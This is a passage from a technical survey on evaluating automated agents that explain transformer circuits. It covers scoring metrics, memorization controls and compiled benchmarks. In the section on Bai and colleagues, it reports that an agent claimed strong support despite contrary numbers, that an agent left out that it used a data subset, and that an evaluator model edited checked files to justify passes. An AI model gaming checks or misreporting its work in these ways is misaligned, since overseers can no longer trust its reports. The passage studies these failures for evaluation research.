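Experiments by Khan and colleagues show that two summaries of the same analysis can differ in quality. Their system bases a component's role label and description on the same hypothesis. With four language models, it chose the right label for 67 to 79 per cent of components, but its descriptions scored only 0.25 to 0.59 out of 1.

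This is not a direct comparison of grouping and naming, because the labels are a coarse form of naming and the two scores use different scales. Even so, a good label score doesn't guarantee a good description. Qwen-3-Coder scored lowest on both, with 67 per cent for labels and 0.25 for descriptions. Its label score was barely above the 64 per cent achievable from component type alone.

The two scores can also move separately. When Khan and colleagues removed the system's observation step, GPT-5.4's label accuracy fell from 74 to 66 per cent, while its description score went from 0.46 to 0.47.

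### Diagnosing the fault

Looking at the three scores together narrows down what went wrong. In the table below, "high" and "low" are relative to each score's chance level.

| Component functionality | Cluster functionality | Component assignment | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The groups are too fine |
| High | Lower | Lower | The system merged groups or misplaced components after describing them correctly |
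| High | Low | High | The groups are right, but their summaries are wrong |
| Low | Low | High | The system misread an experiment consistently, or its descriptions omit what the experts named the group for |
| Low | Low | Low | The descriptions were probably wrong before grouping began |

These patterns suggest where to look but can't prove the cause. A low naming score could also come from a bad judge or a doubtful expert label, so someone still has to read the descriptions.

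B-cubed precision and recall also help because they distinguish merging errors from splitting errors. Putting every head in its own group gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.33, while merging the duplicate token and induction heads gives a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 1.

Homogeneity and completeness are another such pair, which *A Practioner's Guide to Evaluating Entity Resolution Results* (2015) describes as somewhat analogous to precision and recall. However, completeness is a poor test for splitting. *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-off* (2026) shows that it stays above zero even when every item is alone, where it equals

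completeness = H(C) / log N

An answer that puts every item in its own group scores H(C)/log₂ N, where H(C) is the entropy of the expert grouping and N is the number of items. For the 18 heads, this is 2.53/4.17, or 0.61. The failure to group anything is easier to see in B-cubed recall.

### Why an average hides the fault

An average of the grouping and naming scores doesn't show which step needs improvement. If a system puts every head in its own group and names each one correctly, its component assignment accuracy is 33 per cent and its cluster functionality accuracy is 100 per cent, which average to 67 per cent. A system with perfect groups but only two correct names out of six has the same average, even though it needs better descriptions and the first system needs a better grouping step.

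The harmonic mean, which penalizes a low score more heavily, doesn't help here either. It is 50 per cent for both systems.

The weights used to average the two scores can also change which system looks better. With equal weights, the merged groups score 87 per cent and the swapped names 83. If grouping counts twice as much as naming, the merged groups score 86 per cent and the swapped names 89. *Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio* (2014) describes the same problem with purity, which penalizes mixing, and inverse purity, which penalizes splitting. Because these two scores trade off against each other, the result depends heavily on how the evaluator combines them.

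### What to report together

Besides the grouping and naming scores, a report should give their chance levels, the number of groups on each side, and the overlap table with the judge's choices. Here is such a table for a hypothetical run with several faults:

| Automated group | Duplicate token | S-inhibition | Name mover | Previous token | Induction | Negative name mover | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
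| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Induction |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | S-inhibition |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | S-inhibition |
| D | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Name mover |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Duplicate token |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Negative name mover |

Component assignment accuracy is 67 per cent and cluster functionality accuracy is 72 per cent, so the system looks about equally good at both tasks. It has the same number of groups as the experts only because it merged two of their groups and split another, so the matching count doesn't show that it divided the circuit at the right level of detail.

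The table shows how much each fault lowered the scores. If we match each automated group with the expert group it shares the most heads with, 14 heads are in the right place, so mixed groups account for four errors. Groups B and C can't both be matched with the S-inhibition heads, which adds two errors and leaves 12 out of 18 heads correctly grouped. The mixed groups also limit the naming score to 89 per cent, and the wrong name for group E accounts for the other 17 points lost.

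Chance alone produces a higher score for grouping than for naming. If we keep the group sizes and shuffle the heads within each token position, component assignment accuracy averages 60 per cent. If we also keep the judge's choices, cluster functionality accuracy averages 34 per cent. After correcting for chance, the grouping score is only 0.18 and the naming score is 0.58.

The overlap table is enough to recalculate the ARI, B-cubed and both of these accuracy scores. It doesn't contain the judge's choices for single heads, so the evaluator should list those separately. Each run also needs its own table, because group A in one run may be unrelated to group A in the next. If half the runs split every group and the other half merge them, the average number of groups could look right even though no run produced a good grouping.

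## What the test on six published circuits found, and how much of it is recall

Haklay and colleagues used the three scores to compare two automated systems, which they call agentic and one-shot. Both use Claude Opus 4.1, a model Anthropic released in 2025, to explain the components of a circuit that experts have already identified. The agentic system chooses its own experiments, while the one-shot system works from a fixed set of results.

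### How the two systems work

The agent studies one component at a time. Its instructions name the component by layer and head, give example sentences from the task, and say which token position matters. It starts with attention patterns and logit lens results for ten prompts. In each round it interprets the latest results, writes down a few hypotheses, and requests experiments that could tell them apart. It has four tools: attention patterns, the logit lens, activation patching, and a list of a prompt's tokens by position. It can write its own prompts, and its instructions require it to run patching experiments.

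Haklay and colleagues published part of the agent's work on head 9.9, one of the name movers. In the initial results, the head put a weight of 0.87 on "Ryan" when Kenneth was giving something away, and 0.81 on "Joseph" when Gregory was. The agent proposed five explanations, including that the head finds the recipient of a giving verb, that it finds whichever person isn't acting, and that it simply attends to names early in the sentence. The agent then requested attention patterns on sentences without a giving verb, such as "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", and on sentences with the names in a different order or with three people. In other experiments, it replaced the people with a company and its client.

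Claude then groups the finished descriptions without running new experiments, so it can't test the model again when it is unsure about two similar heads.

In the one-shot system, Claude writes a description after a single reading of the output of all the tools on ten prompts. For patching, the researchers drew ten counterfactual prompts at random from the task's dataset. Two random sentences about people giving things usually differ in the names, the place and the object, so patching between them can't isolate one kind of information. The agent can avoid this by writing a pair of prompts that differ in only one respect.

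### No consistent gain from autonomy

The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. Each system's scores are averages over the three analyses and fifteen groupings per circuit.

Both systems did fairly well on the six tasks, though neither matched the experts consistently. Haklay and colleagues describe them as competitive with the published analyses. The agent's extra experiments brought no consistent improvement over the one-shot system, and the two scored about the same overall.

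"Competitive" is hard to interpret without a chance level, since sorting the entity-tracking heads by token position alone scores 92 per cent for grouping. Nobody has measured how well a second team of experts would do, so "competitive" also doesn't mean that the systems did as well as one.

The tie between the systems is also uncertain. If a system's score on one circuit varies between analyses with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the difference between two averages of three analyses has a standard error of 8 × √(2/3), or about 6.5 points. An ordinary t-test would then not detect a difference smaller than about 18 points. The comparison could therefore have missed real gains on single circuits, though a large gain on most of the six tasks would have been harder to miss.

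The tie has several plausible explanations. The two systems share a model, a grouping step and most of their initial evidence. For a head like 9.9, that evidence may be enough, because the expert description is mostly that the head attends to the recipient's name and raises that name's score. The agent's further experiments tested whether the head also responds to companies or to other verbs. The reference doesn't cover those questions, so even correct answers couldn't raise the agent's score.

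Another possible explanation is that both systems relied on answers Claude recalled from memory. If most of the descriptions came from recall, the number of experiments each system ran would make little difference.

### Judging the investigation as well as the answer

Haklay and colleagues reply that their scores don't measure how a system reached its conclusions. Two researchers can give the same answer after very different investigations. Only the agent can revise a hypothesis or look for cases where it fails, which Haklay and colleagues regard as a major advantage.

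The scores do miss something, as the record for head 9.9 shows. The agent reported that patching didn't transfer specific names, and concluded that the head carries structural information instead of a name's identity. But two other name movers still copy the original name when the agent replaces the output of 9.9, so the model might not predict the new name even if 9.9 does carry it. The same record probably contains a smaller mistake. The agent requested attention patterns from token position 10 in three test sentences, although the first sentence is a word longer than the other two. Unless the tokenizer splits the names in a way that offsets the extra word, at least one pattern came from the wrong token. A judge could still match the description with the name movers despite both problems.

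The record shows an agent designing sensible experiments but drawing a wrong conclusion from them. An evaluator who wants to give credit for the investigation therefore has to check whether it was done well.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an automated evaluator for this purpose. It reads a research report together with its plan, code and data, reruns the experiments, and fills in a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The questions cover three things:

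- **Coherence:** whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs and gives the reported results again.
- **Generalizability:** whether the findings hold for new data, a new model or a related task.

The evaluation covered 30 interpretability projects. Research agents produced 20 of them, ten by replicating published work and ten by studying open questions, and people wrote the other ten. Over 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 per cent failed at least one coherence check.

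In its replication of the indirect-object circuit, the agent isolated a set of heads and measured how much of the normal gap between the logits for the two names remained. The result was −4.2 per cent, so the supposed circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. Wang and colleagues got 87 per cent for theirs. The agent still reported that its results strongly supported the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suggest that it may have remembered the published conclusion from its training data.

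On the acronym task, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The evaluator got 0.72 on the full dataset. Because the correct figure was better, a reader who looked only at outcomes would have had little reason to object.

The evaluator agreed with human experts on more than 80 per cent of checklist items. It caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts found and reported 51 they had missed. Agreement averaged about 45 per cent for versions of the evaluator that couldn't run the code, which is good evidence that reading a report isn't enough. But the experts were three of the paper's own authors, and each project had only one human reviewer. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, despite instructions not to.

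Checks like these would probably catch the wrong token position in the record for head 9.9, but they are less useful for detecting recall. Recall was apparent in the indirect-object replication because the numbers contradicted the conclusion. A system that recalled the right answer and then ran a few clean experiments to confirm it would pass every check.

### From agreement to understanding

People want automated systems to explain circuits that nobody has analysed. Replicating published work matters mainly as evidence that a system could do this, and the argument goes roughly like this:

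1. The system's account agrees with the experts' account.
2. The experts' account is right.
3. The system reached its account by examining the model.
4. Therefore the system can work out what components do, including in new circuits.

The faulty labels in the references weaken step 2. Step 3 is the more serious problem, because without it we can't infer anything about new circuits, even from perfect agreement with a perfect reference.

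A high score is evidence of analysis only if a system that can't analyse would be unlikely to get one:

odds after the test = odds before × P(high score | can analyse) / P(high score | can only recall)

Suppose a system that can analyze circuits scores high nine times out of ten, and a system that only remembers the paper scores high eight times out of ten. A high score then multiplies the odds that a system is analyzing rather than remembering by only about 1.1, which should barely change anyone's mind. On a circuit that was never in the training data, the second system might score high only one time in ten, and a high score would multiply those odds by nine.

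### What the models remember

To find out what Claude already knew, Haklay and colleagues gave it the name of the indirect-object circuit and one example sentence, and asked for all the heads and their roles. Claude had no tools or web access. They also asked GPT-5, the judge, the same question. The table compares the two published answers with the expert reference.

| Expert group | Heads | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
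|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | All three, plus 1.4 and 2.2 | None |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | All four | 7.9, plus 7.6 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | All three | 9.6, 9.9 |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Both | None, but lists 0.1 and 0.10 here |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | All four | 5.8, 6.9 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Neither | 10.7 |
| **Right role** | **18** | **16** | **6** |

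Claude's answer is nearly a copy of the reference. Its only errors among the 18 heads are giving head 2.2 two roles and leaving out the two negative name movers. A system that submitted this list without running any experiments would have a component functionality accuracy of 89 per cent if the judge accepted its answer for 2.2. Its grouping could be perfect if it put the two missing heads together, because they make up the experts' sixth group.

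GPT-5 recalled much less and wrongly attributed the work to Anthropic, but even partial recall could affect its judgements. The agent's description of head 9.9 and its one-sentence summary both begin with the layer and head numbers. If the judge is given that text, it could match the description to the name movers by recalling the numbers rather than by comparing functions. Removing the numbers before judging would prevent this and take almost no effort.

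Haklay and colleagues say they could easily have missed the problem, because Claude never stated during an analysis that it recognized the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's terms. The one-shot system did once describe head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. They were most surprised that neither system reproduced the circuit perfectly, even though both effectively had the answer already.

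A difference in instructions could explain the imperfect scores. For the recall question, Claude was asked for everything it knew about a named circuit, while the agent is asked about a single head and told to rely only on experimental results. A model that follows the agent's instructions might use only part of what it remembers, or not mention it at all. A mediocre score is therefore no evidence that a system didn't already know the answer, and unfamiliar wording doesn't show that it worked the answer out from the experiments.

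### Guessing without remembering

By contrast, when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude several times about the entity-tracking circuit, it said each time that it didn't recognize the circuit and couldn't name its heads. It then described how such a circuit would probably work, and the description broadly resembled the published one.

In Claude's description, early heads link each object to its box, and middle heads move this information to where later heads can use it. When the question mentions Box Z, some heads attend to the earlier mention of that box. Late heads then attend from the last token to the object and copy it. These late heads correspond to the value fetchers, the largest group of heads in the expert description.

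Claude's answer differs from the experts' account in two ways. The experts say the heads pass along the position of the right object, which Claude didn't mention. Claude also placed the last step in layers 8 to 11, which would suit a 12-layer model like GPT-2 small, but the value fetchers in LLaMA-7B are in layers 14 to 29.

But a guess at this level of detail could still score very well without using any attention patterns, because the system has the token position of every component. Suppose it describes every head at the last token as fetching the object, every head at the box label in the question as locating the right box, and every head at the earlier mention of that label as collecting information about the box. If the judge matches these descriptions with the value fetchers, position detectors and structure readers, 59 of the 64 entries are right, which gives a naming score of 92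 per cent.

Haklay and colleagues point out that guessing is easier because researchers have documented only a few behaviours in circuits. Many tasks need some heads that find a relevant token and others that copy it to the end. Someone who knows the indirect-object circuit can more easily guess the coloured-objects circuit, which also has heads that detect repetition and heads that move the answer.

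This kind of guessing is legitimate. Human researchers also start from what they know about other circuits, as Wang and colleagues did when they looked for induction heads. But researchers are expected to test their guesses, and a guess can get a full replication score without being tested.

Claude's denial doesn't rule out memory. A model might not connect the name "Entity Tracking circuit" with a paper it was trained on, but still reproduce the paper's ideas when given the example sentences. All six analyses were public by 2024, so any of them could have been in the training data.

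### Mixing noise into the evidence

Haklay and colleagues then tested whether Claude uses the experimental results at all. They shuffled the output of each tool and mixed it with the real output:

result shown = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

Shuffling moves the weights in an attention pattern to random tokens in the sentence. It moves the probabilities from the logit lens, and the changes in probability from patching, to random words in the vocabulary. At α = 0 each system receives the real results, and at α = 1 it receives only shuffled ones. The researchers ran both systems on the indirect-object circuit at α = 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, with three random seeds, and measured component functionality accuracy.

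Both systems lost little accuracy up to a noise level of about 0.7 and a lot beyond that. A system that worked purely from memory would score the same at every noise level, so Haklay and colleagues conclude that memory alone can't explain their behavior.

The flat part of the curve is ambiguous. It could mean that memory fills in for weak evidence, but the evidence may also still be readable. Take the prompt in which head 9.9 puts a weight of 0.87 on "Ryan", and ignore the small weights on other tokens:

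| α | Weight on "Ryan" | Weight on a random token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.87 |

At 0.7 the false peak is more than twice as high as the real one. But if every prompt gets its own shuffle, only the real peak stays on the recipient's name, so a careful reader with ten prompts to compare could still find the pattern. The logit lens is even easier to read, because the false peak falls on a random word out of about 50,000, and the recipient's name next to it on the list looks far more plausible. So a system with no memory of the paper could also produce the flat part of the curve.

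The drop in score at high noise is the stronger evidence, and it rules out pure recall, but recall may still have helped. Claude might remember a component's role, treat it as one hypothesis, and keep it if the results seem to fit. That would raise its score on clean data even though it also needs the data. At high noise the results would stop fitting, and Claude might abandon the right answer, which is more likely because it was told to rely only on experimental results. In that case, the drop shows that bad evidence can override memory, but not how much memory contributed when the evidence was good.

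Accuracy at α = 1 would be a better clue, since the system then has the head's number, its token position and the task, but no useful results. Choosing at random among the expert groups at the right position scores 47 per cent on this circuit. A system that remembered half of the heads and guessed the others in this way would score about 74 per cent. A score well above 47 per cent would therefore suggest recall or informed guessing. A score near 47 per cent wouldn't rule out recall, because noise can also lead the system to give a different answer from the one it remembers.

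The test also covers only one circuit. It says nothing about guessing on entity tracking or the other four tasks.

### Controls that would separate recall from analysis

The simplest control is to run the same system with its tools switched off. It would have to describe the component's role from only the component's number, the token position and the example sentences. The evaluator would score these descriptions with the same judge and use the result, instead of the chance level, as the baseline for correcting the system's score.

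If the score without experiments is 89 per cent, as Claude's list would suggest for the indirect-object heads, a perfect system can improve on this baseline by only two heads. The circuit would then be nearly useless for testing Claude Opus 4.1. On a less famous circuit, the baseline would mostly measure guessing, and there would be more room to improve.

Subtracting the baseline could remove credit for real work, because a system might know an answer and still not use it during an ordinary analysis. Changing the identities of the heads avoids this problem, because the recalled answer then differs from the one the evidence supports.

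Heads in the same layer work in parallel and the model adds up their outputs, so a researcher can swap the weights of two heads in a layer without changing what the model computes. In layer 10, head 10.0 is a name mover and 10.7 is a negative name mover. After the swap, head 10.0 lowers the score of the name it attends to. A system that relies on its experiments would find this effect, but one that relies on memory would still call the head a name mover.

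Layer 10 is the only layer in this circuit with heads from two expert groups. To test the others, the researcher would have to relabel heads across layers, for instance by having the tools return results for 8.6 whenever the agent asks about 9.9. The two heads act at the same token position, so position wouldn't reveal the swap. The evaluator could then count how many descriptions fit the head the agent studied, how many fit the published role of the head whose number it was given, and how many fit neither. The relabelling would have to be the same for every tool call, because the agent can ask about other heads and might notice a contradiction.

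Unlike added noise, these swaps don't degrade the evidence. But the example sentences are still recognizable, so the agent could remember that the circuit has name movers and S-inhibition heads without knowing which heads play those roles. It would then choose each head's role from a short list, which is much easier than discovering the roles.

The evaluator can rule out recall completely only by using a circuit whose analysis was absent from the model's training data. Experts would have to analyse a circuit and keep the answer private, or the evaluator would have to use an analysis that appeared after the model's training ended. Both options take a lot of work, and each circuit stops being useful once models have trained on the answer. The model could still guess, so the evaluator would still need the baseline without experiments.

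### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the six-circuit test with a newer model. The closest follow-up is by Khan and colleagues, who used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen-3-Coder. They left the two indirect-object tasks out of their benchmark because of the evidence of memorization. They also tried their system on one circuit from an ordinary language model, a set of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of the ten correctly, while GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right.

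That is a good result for much newer systems, but other researchers published an analysis of the addition circuit in 2025, so it might have been in the models' training data. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that memorization remains a concern for circuits in naturally trained models.

A stronger model would probably run better experiments on the six circuits, but it might also remember more about them from its training. The paper by Haklay and colleagues adds to this problem for any model trained on its appendix, which lists the group and description of every component in all six circuits, including the entity-tracking heads that Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't name.

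## Circuits whose component roles are known in advance

When published analyses serve as the reference, the expert labels may be wrong, and the automated method may have memorized the answers. An evaluator can avoid both problems by deciding what each component should do and then building a network that does it.

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tried a simple version of this idea, using over 2,000 small functions instead of network components. One function reverses a word, and another gives a country's capital unless the country is in Asia. A language model ran each function on inputs of its choice and then described it. A second model, the judge, received the description and three input-output pairs, and picked the pair that matched the description. Guessing would succeed 33 per cent of the time.

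GPT-4's descriptions of the functions on strings of letters scored 82 per cent on this test. But when GPT-4 wrote its answers as code, the code matched the function only 23 per cent of the time. A rough description can be enough to rule out two unrelated pairs, but code matches the function only if the details are right. Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately.

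### Compiling a program into a transformer

A few months before FIND, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, had shown how to build whole transformers from components with known roles. Tracr is a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations resemble what transformers do. One example is the model from the earlier rubric that outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x":

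```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over the selection. For the input "x a c x", the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr uses MLP layers to implement operations on single positions and attention heads to implement operations that combine positions. In a head, "select" determines the QK matrices and "aggregate" determines the OV matrices. Here the first MLP layer computes is_x and a head in the second layer computes frac_prevs, so the role of each is known from the start.

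The compiled models differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable has its own place in the residual stream, which makes them unusually easy to interpret. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more natural by training a compressed version. For a sorting program, the compressed model got nearly every answer right, but it seemed to store the target positions in a different format from the compiled one. They concluded that the compiler's annotations were no longer an exact ground truth for the compressed model.

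### Retraining without losing the circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained ordinary-looking transformers to respond to interventions as the compiled ones do. For each variable V in the program, training reduces

Loss( H(b | V from s), L(b | Π(V) from s) )

H is the compiled model, L is the new one, b and s are two inputs, and Π(V) is the set of components in L that should compute V. "V from s" means that the model runs on b, but V takes the value it had on s. Suppose b is "a a" and s is "x a". If we take the output of the first MLP layer from s, the model should output 1, 1/2, even though b contains no "x".

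This leaves a loophole, because components outside the circuit could take over some of the computation. Gupta and colleagues found that they did, and added a second term:

Loss( y_b, L(b | U from s) )

Here U is a component outside the circuit and y_b is the right answer for b. The term penalizes the model if changing U changes the answer.

The main 16 models passed both kinds of test on every held-out input, and in the example that Gupta and colleagues plot, the weights are distributed much like those of a normally trained model. The evidence for their circuits is strong but not perfect. Replacing a component's output with its average affected the answer only for components in the circuit, but replacing it with zeros also affected the answer for some components outside it. Gupta and colleagues say the circuits may not be entirely true, but they add that researchers widely regard replacement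 with zeros as unreliable.

### From program variables to descriptions

InterpBench has 86 models but no descriptions of their components. Khan and colleagues wrote descriptions for 84 of the models to make AgenticInterpBench, which covers 120 MLP layers and 43 attention heads. For each component, they looked up the program variable it computes, chose one of the five role labels described earlier, and wrote a short note on what it does in the model's task.

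In the running-fraction model, for example, the variable frac_prevs belongs to head 2 of the second layer. This was head 0 in the compiled version, but Gupta and colleagues assigned heads at random, so the head's role can't be inferred from its number. Khan and colleagues labelled the head an aggregator and noted that it attends over previous positions to compute the fraction.

The variable is certain, but the description is still a human judgement. An agent described this head as attending mainly to the "x" positions, and received half credit because the reference pattern is uniform, as it is in the program. However, the retraining constrains only the head's output, so the new head could have learned to produce it with uneven attention. Khan and colleagues justify the score by citing the reference and do not mention measuring the trained head. The agent may have been right, and checking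 the trained head's attention pattern would settle it.

### How four language models did

Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), receives the list of components and some input-output examples, but no description of the task. For each component, it writes and runs code to observe the component, proposes a role, and tests the proposal with an intervention. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, making at most three attempts in total.

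On the running-fraction model, HyVE with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found that the first MLP layer's output for "x" was a distance of about 2.65 from its outputs for other letters, which were at most 0.07 from each other. It proposed that the layer detects "x". When it then swapped the layer's outputs between "x" and another letter, the swap had 97 to 99 per cent of the effect of changing the letter itself.

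The table gives the results on the full benchmark, with two ways of guessing the labels for comparison.

| Model | Label accuracy | Description quality | Task accuracy | Share of code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
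| Guess from component type | 0.64 | | | |
| Always "mapper" | 0.44 | | | |

Task accuracy is the share of circuits for which the agent correctly described the overall task. It is weak evidence that the agent understood the components, because the examples alone can reveal the task. HyVE's instructions tell it to trust the examples if they conflict with its findings about the mechanism.

A comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, supports this. Claude Code matched HyVE's task accuracy of 0.77 on 31 of the circuits when both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it intervened on the model in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the model.

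The models failed at different stages. Two people rated the proposed tests for 17 components on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4's tests were the soundest, at 1.71, compared with 1.24 for Claude's, but almost half of its code runs failed. Qwen-3-Coder's tests scored 0.71, and the model more often proposed roles that went beyond what it had observed.

Running the tests helped somewhat. Without them, Claude's label accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.73 and its description score from 0.58 to 0.51. Haklay and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from extra experiments on published circuits. Perhaps experiments matter more when a model can't recall the answer, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

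### What the gap between labels and descriptions shows

Although the label and description scores use different scales, together they put a limit on how often the label was right and the description wasn't. The share of fully correct descriptions can't be higher than the description score, because partial credit only adds to it. Therefore

share with a right label but an imperfect description ≥ label accuracy − description score

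For Claude this is at least 21 per cent of components (0.79 − 0.58). The minimum is 17 per cent for Gemini, 28 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 42 per cent for Qwen-3-Coder. These minimums are partly due to keeping the lower of two judges' scores. With the more lenient judge for each model, they range from 9 to 39 per cent.

An agent can often identify the kind of operation a component performs without getting the details right. For example, it may label a head an aggregator but be wrong about which positions the head combines or what it counts.

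The label scores also look much better than they are. All four models easily beat always answering "mapper", but guessing from component type is a stronger baseline. Correcting for this baseline in the same way as for chance gives 0.42 for Claude, 0.34 for Gemini, 0.28 for GPT-5.4 and 0.09 for Qwen-3-Coder. These are lower than the description scores, so the labels aren't clearly the easier test. We can't correct the description scores in the same way because nobody has measured what an uninformed description would score.

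### Whether the judges agree with people

The table gives Cohen's kappa for both rounds of Khan and colleagues' human check, the first of which covered only GPT-5.4 and Claude.

| What they rated | Models | Ratings | Between people | Between judges and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component descriptions | 2 | 110 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Component descriptions | 4 | 68 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Task descriptions | 2 | 62 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
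| Task descriptions | 4 | 40 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Proposed tests | 2 | 110 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Proposed tests | 4 | 68 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The judges agreed with people on component descriptions almost as much as the people agreed with each other. The 68 ratings cover only 17 components, so they provide less evidence about unusual roles than a count of 68 implies. People and judges also compared every description with the same reference note. If the note about uniform attention is wrong, both would mark down a correct description, and kappa would still be high.

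Agreement was much lower on whether a proposed test was sound, even between people. This is a problem for scoring an agent's investigation in addition to its answer. Khan and colleagues left these ratings out of the benchmark's official scores.

### An arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B

HyVE's only test on a normally trained model used the Llama-3-8B circuit for adding three numbers. Five of the circuit's ten components are attention heads that carry the numbers to the last token. One of these, head 16.21, puts 98 per cent of its attention on the first number, and removing its output at the last token cuts accuracy from 100 to 19 per cent.

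Four of the other components appear to contribute to the answer when examined with the logit lens, but removing any one of them changes accuracy by at most 1 percentage point.

Three people rated each description, and the majority decided. The table converts their ratings to the scale used for the benchmark.

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Score on this circuit | Score on the benchmark |
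|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

Gemini had the best description score on the benchmark but by far the worst here, because it often treated logit lens and positional signals as proof of a causal role. Claude and GPT-5.4 did better here than on the benchmark. Ten components are too few for a reliable ranking, and the raters were different from the benchmark's, but a benchmark score evidently doesn't predict how well an agent will explain a real circuit.

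One agent correctly identified head 16.1 as a backup that matters only when two other heads are disabled. It first proposed that the head was a main route for the third number, but removing the head had no effect, so it revised the proposal and tested the new one by disabling all three heads.

Recall is a less likely explanation for the addition circuit than for the indirect-object circuit, because the original analysis of the addition circuit appeared after the models' reported training cutoffs and did not give a role for each component. Khan and colleagues had to work out those roles by experiment, so their reference is another expert analysis and carries the usual risk of human error.

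### What the benchmark cannot test

Compiled circuits make recall less likely, but agents can still guess what the components do. Anyone who knows that a first-layer MLP and a second-layer head together compute a running fraction of "x" could probably write both reference notes without examining the model. Khan and colleagues removed HyVE's observations and its tests separately but not together, so we don't know how well guessing alone would do.

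The answers are also public now, but new compiled circuits are easier to make than new expert analyses. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs in InterpBench, and training a model usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card. An evaluator could make new circuits after a language model's release, though someone would still have to write their descriptions.

A harder limitation is that RASP can't express everything real circuits do. Lindner and colleagues point out that components in real models often raise or lower the probability of certain tokens, which RASP can't represent. A compiled circuit therefore can't contain a negative name mover. Each compiled model also performs only one task, so an agent doesn't have to separate a component's role in that task from unrelated roles. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method,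 not as full validation.

The benchmark hardly tests grouping because its circuits are small, with 1.94 components on average and ten at most. There are only two ways to group two components, compared with about 680 billion for the 18 indirect-object heads. Each component also normally computes its own variable, so the correct grouping would usually leave every component on its own.

InterpBench's training method could produce circuits with known groups of components, because it allows several components to share one variable. Gupta and colleagues did this in a simplified indirect-object model, assigning each of three steps to a whole layer of four heads. The layer number alone reveals those groups, but an evaluator could instead assign two variables to different heads in the same layer. The evaluator would then need to check that every head in a group helps compute its variable, since training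 swaps the outputs of the whole group at once and one head could compute the variable alone.

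## Checking groups and names against the model's behaviour

With expert analyses and compiled circuits, an evaluator scores a system against an answer written beforehand. The evaluator can also check the system's account against the network itself. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should have little effect on the network's behaviour. If the description of a feature is right, a reader should be able to use it to predict which sentences activate the feature. Tests like these need no expert answer, so the evaluator can apply them to the experts' groups and names as well as the system's.

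### Exchanging the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a test of this kind for groups of attention heads. They take two heads from a circuit, exchange their key and query matrices (KQ), which determine where each head attends, and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. Separately, they exchange the output and value matrices (OV), which determine what each head writes. The distance between the two heads is the average of the two changes:

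dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ · ( √JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂) )

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities before and after the exchange. For two distributions P and Q with the average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ · Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ · Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

With base-2 logarithms, its square root runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common.

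Take name mover 10.0 and negative name mover 10.7, and suppose that the model gives "Mary" a probability of 80 per cent and "John" 20. Both heads attend to the same names, so exchanging their KQ matrices might only move the probabilities to 78 and 22. Exchanging the OV matrices makes each head write what the other used to write, which might move them to 50 and 50. The square roots are then 0.02 and 0.27, and the distance is about 0.15. (These probabilities are invented.)

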